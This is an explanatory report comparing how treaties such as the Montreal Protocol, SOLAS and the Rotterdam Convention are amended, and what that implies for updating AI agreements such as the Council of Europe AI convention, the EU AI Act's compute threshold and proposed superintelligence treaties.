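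1. The parties review the limits at least every four years, using assessments by panels of experts in science, technology and economics.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment as a last resort. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
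4. The United Nations, which keeps the official treaty records, notifies every party. The adjustment binds all of them six months later, unless the parties have chosen another date.

The procedure is quick. The parties agreed on a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for every party on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The protocol explicitly makes adjustments binding, unlike the methyl bromide decisions that an American court declined to enforce.

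The parties adjusted the limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and some of the changes were large. The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. After the adjustments of 1990 and 1992, those countries had to end almost all of that consumption by January 1996, and no parliament had to ratify the stricter limits.

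Adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty, by contrast, requires an ordinary amendment under Article 2(10), so the new control binds only the parties that ratify it. A country that joined in 1987 had accepted limits on named chemicals and agreed that the others could tighten them, but it had not agreed to limits on other chemicals its factories might depend on. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can add to a list more easily because the treaty's ban already covers unlisted chemicals. The ozone treaty has no such general ban, so controlling a new substance creates a new obligation.

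The parties used both procedures in Montreal in September 1997. The adjustments took effect six months after the official United Nations notice, while the amendment needed ratifications and took effect only in November 1999. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs, the gases that had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, under the treaty. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate, so the amendment also gave the treaty a new purpose. It entered into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

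### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, says it adopted tacit acceptance because its earlier method caused long delays. Under several older conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, such as two-thirds, had formally accepted it. The IMO's founding convention still works this way. In November 1991, members adopted an amendment to give one committee a formal place in the organisation. It took effect in December 2008, according to the legal database i-law. The process took 17 years because a majority had to ratify the amendment, which then bound all members, including those that had never accepted it.

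The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) uses tacit acceptance, which counts governments as accepting a change unless they object. Two-thirds of the governments present and voting can adopt a change to most of its technical rules. Governments then have two years to object, though the same majority can shorten this to no less than one year. The change fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage, according to Article VIII as i-law reproduces it. Otherwise, it enters into force six months after the deadline for every party that has not objected.

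In May 2024, for example, governments adopted a duty to report shipping containers lost overboard, which can damage other ships. The ship's master must now alert vessels nearby, the nearest coastal state and the state where the ship is registered, as the IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* describes. The objection period ended in July 2025, and the duty took effect on 1 January 2026, about 19 months after adoption.

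A government that dislikes a shipping safety rule can object and not be bound by it. The need to enter foreign ports limits the effect of this opt-out, because ships that ignore a rule may have trouble in countries that apply it. An opt-out does more damage where the objector doesn't need other countries' cooperation, as with a whaling fleet on the high seas.

Tacit acceptance speeds up an amendment only after members have adopted it. In April 2025 a committee of IMO members voted 63 to 16 for a "net-zero framework" that would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The framework would amend MARPOL, the IMO's pollution treaty, by tacit acceptance. But the United States and Saudi Arabia led a campaign against it, and the American government threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. In October 2025 members voted 57 to 49 to postpone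 the decision on adoption for a year.

IMO members postponed the Net-Zero Framework again on 4 December 2026, as the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reported. Most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still supported the framework. But the meeting at which they could have voted on adoption never resumed, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), and several delegations had begun to argue that compulsory payments did not belong in the part of MARPOL that the framework would amend.

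Members instead approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks. It would let companies invest in cleaner shipping and earn returns, rather than pay into a fund as in the original plan. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). No state had a formal veto. A powerful government can block an update without one by winning over or frightening enough of the others, although that takes far more effort than using a veto.

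### The asbestos deadlock

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, covers trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban any. If a chemical is on the convention's main list, Annex III, importing countries receive information about the dangers and decide whether to accept shipments, and exporting countries must respect their decisions.

The Rotterdam Convention has a different rule for each kind of change, according to *Amendments*, a guide by its secretariat. Amendments to the main text bind only the parties that ratify them. Parties have a year to opt out of changes to most annexes. They can add a chemical to Annex III only by consensus, and the listing then binds all of them. This process is quick when no party objects. In May 2025, the parties agreed to list the pesticide carbosulfan, and their decision made the listing binding on all of them from 22 October.

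The parties have been trying and failing to list chrysotile, or white asbestos, for longer than any other chemical. It causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, but builders in many countries still use it in roofing and pipes. The convention's Chemical Review Committee, made up of 31 government-appointed experts, recommended listing it before the 2006 conference. The parties accepted that it met all the criteria, but Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru blocked the listing.

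The states blocking the listing of chrysotile asbestos have changed over time. In 2011 India unexpectedly agreed to the listing, and other opponents gave way one by one until only Canada objected. A few hours later Kazakhstan and Ukraine went back to objecting, according to Global News' *Canada keeps blocking hazardous chemical listing for asbestos at summit*. Canada later dropped its opposition. India again opposed the listing at a later conference, along with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe and Syria, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

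At the latest conference, in Geneva in May 2025, 34 parties (counting the EU as one) spoke in favour of listing, including Iran, which had blocked it in 2006. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Laos and Belarus opposed it. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025) record their reasons in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*. Russia and Kyrgyzstan denied that there was any evidence of harm, Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient, and India, Laos, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan gave economic reasons. Belarus had only just joined the convention. When updates require consensus, every new member can block them, so a treaty can become harder to update as more states join.

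The parties put chrysotile on the agenda of their next conference, which EnviroNews Nigeria dates to 2027. They did the same with seven other chemicals. They listed only two of the ten under discussion, each after a delay of about ten years. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, countries that used those two had opposed listing them, while countries that produce the remaining chemicals are responsible for nearly all the other blockages. Any country can still ban asbestos imports by itself, but without a listing, a government with few scientists loses the convention's information. Campaigners at the 2025 meeting also complained that the industry cites the missing listing as a sign that chrysotile is safe.

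The pesticide chlorpyrifos allows a fairly direct comparison of rules, because it came before two treaties during the same two weeks in Geneva. The parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting pollutants, agreed to eliminate it. A few days later the parties to the Rotterdam Convention, mostly the same governments, could not agree even to share information about it, because Russia objected. Under the Stockholm Convention, a three-quarters majority can change the lists of restricted chemicals, according to a comparison of environmental treaties on Policy Commons, and a party can opt out. The comparison is imperfect because the Stockholm decision also included a long list of temporary exemptions, which made it easier to accept, though such exemptions are part of the bargaining that happens when no single party can block a decision.

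### The attempt to get round the veto

In 2023 a group of mainly African and other developing countries, supported by the EU, Britain, Australia and others, tried to bypass the veto by adding a new annex. If the parties could not agree to list a chemical in Annex III, those that had ratified the new arrangement could have listed it in Annex VIII by a three-quarters vote. The arrangement would have applied only to the parties that ratified it (Rotterdam Convention, 2023). Asbestos exporters could therefore have stayed out, but importing countries would at least have had an agreed procedure and an official guidance document.

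Creating the annex meant amending the convention, which also needed three-quarters of the votes. Nigeria called for a vote. Russia twice challenged the decision to hold one, and each challenge required a secret ballot, which took several hours. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023), 92 of the 132 parties voting (70 per cent) supported the annex, seven fewer than it needed.

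The result suggests that a treaty body that starts with consensus may find it hard to relax the rule later. Some of the states that voted against the annex had probably never blocked a chemical themselves, but they wanted to keep the option. Governments also know before negotiations begin how much depends on the voting rule. In the talks on a plastic pollution treaty, Saudi Arabia refused to discuss the text until the other countries put the rule on majority voting in brackets, to mark it as not agreed. Iran, India, Brazil and China backed Saudi Arabia, according to Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*

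### Would powerful states stay without a veto?

Defenders of consensus argue that keeping the most capable states in a treaty matters more than passing any particular update. A state that expects to be outvoted may leave or never join, and the remaining members would then be regulating only themselves. This concern is greatest where a few countries have most of the capability, as the United States and China do in advanced AI.

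The whaling convention supports the argument. In September 2018 its commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the convention in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The other members kept their rule but lost one of the few countries it mattered to. The loss was only partial, because Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left.

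Whether a veto persuades powerful states to join is much less clear. The United States signed the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 but has never ratified it, although membership would give it a veto over the main list. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported that the US delegate, attending the 2023 conference as an observer, urged the parties to do more to preserve consensus and warned them against a troubling precedent. Yet the United States did ratify the Montreal Protocol, which allows other countries to tighten its obligations against its will.

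Membership figures also do little to support the defenders' case. The Rotterdam Convention, which has the strictest rule for its main list, had 167 parties in 2025, compared with 186 for the Stockholm Convention and 191 for the Basel Convention. In September 2009, the Montreal Protocol and its parent convention became the first treaties in United Nations history to achieve universal participation, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. But these treaties differ in more than their decision rules. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it and pays developing countries to replace the chemicals they give up, so a government could dislike the voting rule and still find joining worthwhile.

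Broader research fits this explanation. In 2013 the political scientist Thomas Bernauer and three colleagues used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties to test whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. More specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and assistance provisions raised it substantially. The study did not isolate the effect of amendment rules, so it cannot show how many states would be driven away by allowing amendments by majority vote. It suggests, though, that negotiators can offset an unwelcome rule by offering something in return.

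A majority rule may also matter most when nobody uses it, because a government that could lose a vote has a reason to ask for an exemption or a later date while it still has something to trade. The parties to the Montreal Protocol seem to have agreed on every adjustment by consensus, and OPCW members did the same with the Novichok listing in 2019. Their vote on aerosols two years later left a minority that still rejects the result. The asbestos exporters had no reason to bargain, because under consensus they got everything they wanted by waiting.

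Negotiators who want to reassure powerful states can count capability as well as countries, a middle option between giving every state a veto and giving each state one equal vote. Under the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds majority that adopted an adjustment also had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. The largest users could therefore block a change together, but small ones could not. According to the Ozone Secretariat's text of the 1990 amendment, separate majorities of developing countries and other countries replaced this test. The United States ratified that amendment too.

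The tonnage rule in SOLAS has a similar purpose, but it counts ships by where they are registered. Owners register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, mostly for reasons of cost and convenience. Much of the power to block an update therefore belongs to states that neither built the ships nor control the companies that run them. An AI agreement that weighted votes by computing power would have the same problem, because counting chips by the country where they operate would favour different states from counting them by the nationality of their owner or manufacturer.

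## How existing AI agreements can be updated

The first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, gives every party a veto over amendments, even parties with little computing power. It aims to ensure that AI does not undermine human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States negotiated it in the Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention, and opened it for signature in September 2024. It is still not in force. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed AI rules that many countries share. It is a law, not a treaty, and the EU can change parts of it much faster.

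### A definition meant to last

Article 2 of the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input what output to produce. The output may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content, and it may affect the physical world or a virtual one. The article adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment.

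The definition covers only systems that "infer", so a payroll program that applies tax rules written by a person falls outside it. It does cover a spam filter that learned from examples, a chatbot, and an AI agent that books flights. The drafters took the wording from a definition that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had revised in November 2023. The Council of Europe explains in its report on the convention that they wanted wording flexible enough "to stay valid despite future technological developments". Because they copied the OECD's words into the treaty, a later OECD revision would not change the treaty's definition.

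The definition will probably last, for the same reason that "computer system" has lasted in the Budapest Convention. But it does not help a government decide what to do about a particular system. The AI convention has no list of dangerous uses and no compute threshold. Article 1 requires measures that fit the severity and probability of the harm, and each party judges this for itself. As models become more capable, a government can therefore tighten its rules without asking the other parties. It can also do very little, and the others would have only a weak basis in the treaty's wording for complaint.

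The exclusions in Article 3 are more likely to cause disputes. The convention does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company lets thousands of its employees work with a new model for months before selling access to it, one could argue that the model became available for use on the first day, or that the company was still developing it.

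### Recommending an interpretation

The convention's Conference of the Parties could settle such a question, because Article 23 lets it make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application" of the treaty. The AI treaty grants this power explicitly, whereas the parties to the Budapest Convention had to base their guidance notes on a general duty to consult each other. According to the Council of Europe, the recommendations will not be legally binding, but they may be seen as a joint opinion of the parties, who should take them into account in good faith. That is close to the effect of a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention.

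A recommendation's weight will depend on the conference's voting rule, which the treaty leaves open. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force. If the rules require unanimity for interpretations, as the T-CY's rules do for guidance notes, a recommendation will be good evidence that the parties agree on the interpretation. If a majority is enough, a party that voted against the recommendation could cite the whaling judgment to deny that the parties had agreed. Because the rules must be adopted by consensus, any party can hold out for a unanimity requirement.

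The conference has no fixed timetable. Under the treaty, the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, where the organisation's member governments meet. Under the explanatory report, however, the conference can meet only at such a request. The treaty text should prevail, but a government that wanted fewer meetings could cite the report. The conference also has no permanent science board, and may only propose to the Committee of Ministers ways of bringing in experts.

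### Amending the text

An amendment to the Framework Convention has to pass through these steps under Article 28:

1. A party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference proposes the amendment, and the Secretary General sends it to all parties.
2. If the proposal did not come from the conference, the conference gives the Committee of Ministers its opinion.
3. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the amendment.
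4. The parties then accept it one by one. It enters into force 30 days after the last of them has done so.

The drafters meant this procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and thought that states could make major ones through protocols. They required every party's acceptance so that the convention would develop in the same way for everyone. This is a strange choice for minor changes, because one government that has no objection to a correction but never formally accepts it can delay it indefinitely. The Budapest Convention also requires every party's acceptance. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, puts technical changes through its easiest procedure, in which silence counts as consent.

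The third step also gives a say to governments that may never join the convention, because the Committee of Ministers represents all 46 Council of Europe member states. A non-member such as Canada or Japan would have no vote at that stage even if it joined the convention, though it could still refuse to accept the amendment afterwards.

Each party can change how it applies the convention to some companies without the other parties' agreement. The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend this declaration at any time. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The drafters expected these approaches to develop as governments gained experience in regulating companies.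 Amending the declaration is the quickest way to update the convention, but a party can use it to loosen its commitments as well as to tighten them.

The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through its AI Act, so the treaty's practical effect on companies in Europe will depend partly on what the EU does with that law. In July 2026, about two months after the declaration, the EU postponed some of the Act's main duties, which it could do without the consent of any other signatory.

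### Waiting for four more ratifications

Twenty states and the EU had signed the Framework Convention by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

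Fifteen of the signatories are member states, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have also signed. China took no part in the negotiations. Once the treaty is in force, non-member states that did not help negotiate it can join only by invitation, and every existing party must agree to invite them. A party worried that a newcomer might later use a veto could block its invitation.

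Even with quick ratifications, the conference could not start work soon. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the last required ratification. If the four missing ratifications all arrived on 15 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the conference could take until the spring of 2028 to agree on its rules. By then the text would be more than three and a half years old, and the parties might not have issued any interpretations of it.

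### The committee that looks after the treaty

Until the conference exists, the convention's "custodian" is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025). CDNET started work on 1 January 2026, and its mandate runs until the end of 2027. As custodian, it mainly follows and promotes signatures and ratifications. Its mandate does not include recommending interpretations. The committee plans two three-day plenaries a year. Each member state has one vote, including all 27 EU countries. The EU itself, the convention's only party, may attend but cannot vote.

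At the first plenary, in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were trying to speed up ratification. Members also discussed whether the committee should deal only with AI or also with other new technologies, but did not decide, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Türkiye objected to giving observer status to a campaign group, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee closed the matter, reopened it the next day at the Netherlands' request, and postponed the decision until June because members were not unanimous.

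Most of the committee's planned work concerns HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 of the convention requires parties to have measures for identifying and reducing such risks but does not prescribe a method. Suppose a city wants to use AI to help decide who gets housing benefit. Under HUDERIA, officials would first record what the system does, what data it uses and whom it could affect. They would then consult those people, judge how serious and how likely each harm is, and plan how to prevent it. They would repeat the assessment if the system or its use changed.

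The Council of Europe can revise this guidance fairly quickly. CDNET's predecessor adopted materials for COBRA, the first step, on 5 November 2025. The Committee of Ministers had approved them by 25 February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). CDNET is due to add guidance on consulting people and on who is responsible for what by the end of 2026, and guidelines for public purchasing by the end of 2027.

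HUDERIA is easy to revise because it is not binding. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page says parties may use or adapt it "in whole or in part". The method's introduction, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA*, says it is not "intended as an interpretive aid" for the convention. The drafters thus ruled out using HUDERIA to interpret the convention, which is how the cybercrime committee uses its notes for its own treaty. A government would struggle to argue that another had broken the convention by ignoring HUDERIA. If many parties followed the method for years, an interpreter might still treat their conduct as relevant practice, but the disclaimer would weaken that argument.

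### How the EU can move its compute threshold

Unlike the convention, the AI Act contains numbers and lists, and an executive can change some of them. The Act entered into force in August 2024. One part covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and places extra duties on the providers of those with "systemic risk". These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

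Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a typical language model, developers can estimate the number with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

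A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, such as test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users. A small model distilled from a large one could therefore still be designated.

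Article 51 also tells the Commission to change the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a kind of regulation in which it amends details of a law that the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, have entrusted to it. The procedure is as follows:

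1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new figure.
2. It notifies the Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either of them can extend this by another three months.
3. If neither objects, the new figure binds companies throughout the EU.

An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. This resembles tacit acceptance, except that individual countries cannot opt out. No treaty body in the four older regimes has a comparable power. The process is still slow enough that, at the faster estimates of algorithmic progress, a new figure would be wrong by nearly a factor of two by the end of the first three months. The Parliament and the Council granted the power for five years, with automatic renewal unless one of them opposes it, and either can revoke the power at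 any time.

It is less clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the largest training runs grow, more models will pass 10²⁵ operations without being among the most advanced, so the threshold should rise if the aim is to regulate the leading companies. But a given dangerous ability also takes less computation each year, so the threshold should fall if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. The Commission can also designate individual models, which partly reduces the conflict between these aims, but it would have to make a case for each one.

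### Guidelines and alerts

The Commission can also explain the Act without changing it. The Act does not give a number for when a model counts as general-purpose, so the Commission set one in its guidelines of 18 July 2025 on the duties of companies that provide such models. Roughly, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft released for comment that April had used 10²². The Commission thus used guidance to set a numerical threshold and raise it tenfold in three months, which no treaty committee has done.

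Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This matters for keeping the rules current, because companies increasingly improve existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. A company that disagrees with the guidelines can therefore go to court, which is seldom possible for anyone who disagrees with a treaty committee's interpretation.

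Outside scientists can prompt the Commission to act. The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission has capped at 60 members. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it must give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the provider, test the model or designate it as having systemic risk.

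The panel has a more direct route to a decision than the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose advice usually needs a government to turn it into a proposal. The panel's alerts about a single model go straight to the Commission, which can act on them without the member states' agreement but doesn't have to.

### What still needs a new law

The Commission's powers cover only the details that the Parliament and the Council delegated to it, which do not include the dates when the Act's duties begin. Companies were due to start applying the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The delay required an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National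 Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The amending law entered into force about eight months after it was proposed, six days before the deadline. That is fast compared with treaties. It also shows that legislators can move quickly when a change eases the burden on companies, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did each time they raised the limit on fast computers.

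| What changes | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold of 10²⁵ operations | The Commission | Delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| The criteria for designating a model below the threshold | The Commission | Delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| The list of high-risk uses | The Commission, but only within areas that the Act already names | Delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
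| The status of one particular model | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the panel | Individual decision |
| The official reading of terms such as "general-purpose AI model" | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | Non-binding guidelines |
| The definition of an AI system, the list of banned practices and the starting dates | The Parliament and the Council | New law |

The EU can work this way because its members have already accepted common lawmaking, majority votes and a court whose rulings bind them. The states that signed the Framework Convention have accepted none of these under that treaty.

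### The United Nations panel

The UN has set up a scientific body for AI that is not tied to a treaty. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the first members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

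Under the resolution, the panel is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Each year it must write a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can explain what models can do but should not tell governments which rules to adopt. It published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views but do not make binding decisions.

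The panel therefore cannot interpret the Framework Convention or any other treaty, and its findings do not trigger any procedure. If it concluded that a compute threshold was no longer meaningful, the Commission could use the finding as a reason to change the AI Act, but would have no duty to respond. Still, the Assembly could create the panel and appoint its members by majority vote, which avoided the problem that has held up the biological weapons treaty's science body for years. The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, voted against, and this may limit the panel's access to the information it most needs.

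### The voluntary texts of 2026

Companies and governments also made two sets of voluntary promises in the autumn of 2026. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters reported in December 2026 that, under the accord's timetable, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The president's AI task force, which set the deadline for the auditors, is the closest thing the accord has to a body that keeps it up to date, but its known task is to put the commitments into practice, not to revise them. A single government can change or abandon such an arrangement quickly.

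Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to a Next Web report that month, the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Nobody appears to be responsible for revising it, and little in it could go out of date because it sets no such limits.

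## Which design would suit a future AI agreement

No AI treaty in force has a body that can change a compute threshold. Several researchers have drafted treaties or institutions that would create such a body, and their proposals differ mainly in who would control it.

### The published proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². A technical body would propose changes to these thresholds, to the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and to the boundaries of restricted research. If waiting would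 pose a security risk, its Director-General could make such a change immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first the Council would consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto.

The same Council could amend the treaty's main text. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the two Council members agreed. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve each change. None of the older regimes gives two states so much power over the rest.

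In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose that existing national AI safety institutes, which test models for their governments, set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. If the institutes found that a model above the threshold posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that its developer paused. The recommendations include no voting rule for cases where, say, the American and British institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues also report that, in earlier proposals, Miotti and Wasil wanted parties to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggested revising it as often as every couple of months.

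*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, to develop common safeguards and align national compute thresholds. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, describes a joint project of mostly democratic countries to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of them and could decide most matters alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. Members would replace this interim treaty within five years of building such AI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

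In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how states would lift limits on AI, whereas most drafters concentrate on imposing them. Finke assumes China and the NATO countries have agreed on a five-year compute limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

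### Five designs and four situations

The table compares what the responsible body could lawfully do under five hypothetical AI treaties. The first four are modelled on the cybercrime committee, the chemical schedules, the biological review conferences and the export-control experts, respectively. The fifth is a hybrid whose main text contains a broad duty, such as preventing anyone from building a model that could seriously help to kill large numbers of people. Its annex contains a compute threshold, which a technical body can change quickly and the parties confirm later. Scher and colleagues propose a hybrid of this kind.

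| Design | Threshold too high | System outside the definition | Leading state refuses | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance committee | Set a number only if the treaty has none | Agree that the definition covers it, if the wording allows | Adopt an ordinary opinion without it | Publish a statement |
| Fast-changing lists | Amend the annex | Add an entry to the annex | Outvote it | Start an amendment |
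| Periodic review | Recommend an amendment | Declare that the ban covers it | Nothing | Hold a special meeting |
| Small expert group | Revise the list | Write a new entry | Nothing jointly, though members may act alone | Leave members to act alone |
| Hybrid | Lower it at once, for a limited time | Apply the broad duty, then add details | Keep a temporary change until it expires | Lower the threshold or pause a training run |

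The hybrid does best in three of these situations. None of the designs does well when a leading state refuses to agree.

### When cheaper training makes a threshold too high

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and a year later developers can produce the same dangerous ability with 10²⁴. If the treaty left the number out, a guidance committee could supply one, as the European Commission did when it decided which models count as general-purpose. But lowering the number would bring more companies under the rules, and if the committee required unanimity, as the cybercrime committee does, any government could block the change to protect its own companies.

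The chemical and export-control procedures could lawfully change the number, but both have worked best under easier conditions. OPCW members updated their schedules after a notorious poisoning, and Wassenaar members kept raising a limit that manufacturers wanted raised. Periodic review would be far too slow. Scher and colleagues propose three years between review conferences. In that time, the computation needed would fall 27-fold at a factor of 3 per year, or 1,000-fold at a factor of 10.

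Under the hybrid, the Director-General could act the same day. Even at the faster rate, the computation needed would fall by only about 17 per cent during the Council's 30-day review of the change. The Council's decision is the harder part, because both governments would have to approve a limit that hurt their own companies.

A lower threshold also does less if small clusters escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips without inspection. They calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after a little over four years the cluster could achieve in a week what takes 10²⁴ operations today. The technical body would then have to lower the limit on clusters too, and would eventually be regulating ordinary computers.

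For this reason, the draft also restricts research that makes training cheaper. This might slow the decline but would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with common hardware could develop a new approach unnoticed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that any fixed compute limit can hold indefinitely. They suggest verification might instead give governments time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread.

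### When a new kind of system falls outside the definition

Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. None of their training thresholds would apply if a company made an existing model far more capable by running thousands of copies together for several days, because no parameters would change.

A guidance committee would handle this case well if the treaty regulated "AI systems", but not if it regulated "training", because "training" can't fairly be read to include running a finished model. A review conference could declare that the ban covers such systems, as the parties to the biological weapons treaty did for artificially created agents, but perhaps not for five years. Technical experts could write a precise entry sooner, though the trouble over intrusion software suggests they should consult outside researchers before adopting it.

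Under a hybrid, the broad duty would apply from the first day. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans the development of superintelligence "by any means", and the draft's technical body could both interpret and modify the categories of restricted research. Having both powers would avoid much of the argument that followed the chemical treaty's vote on aerosols. A state could still object that the body had gone too far, but not that it had disguised an amendment as an interpretation, because the parties would have accepted both powers when they joined.

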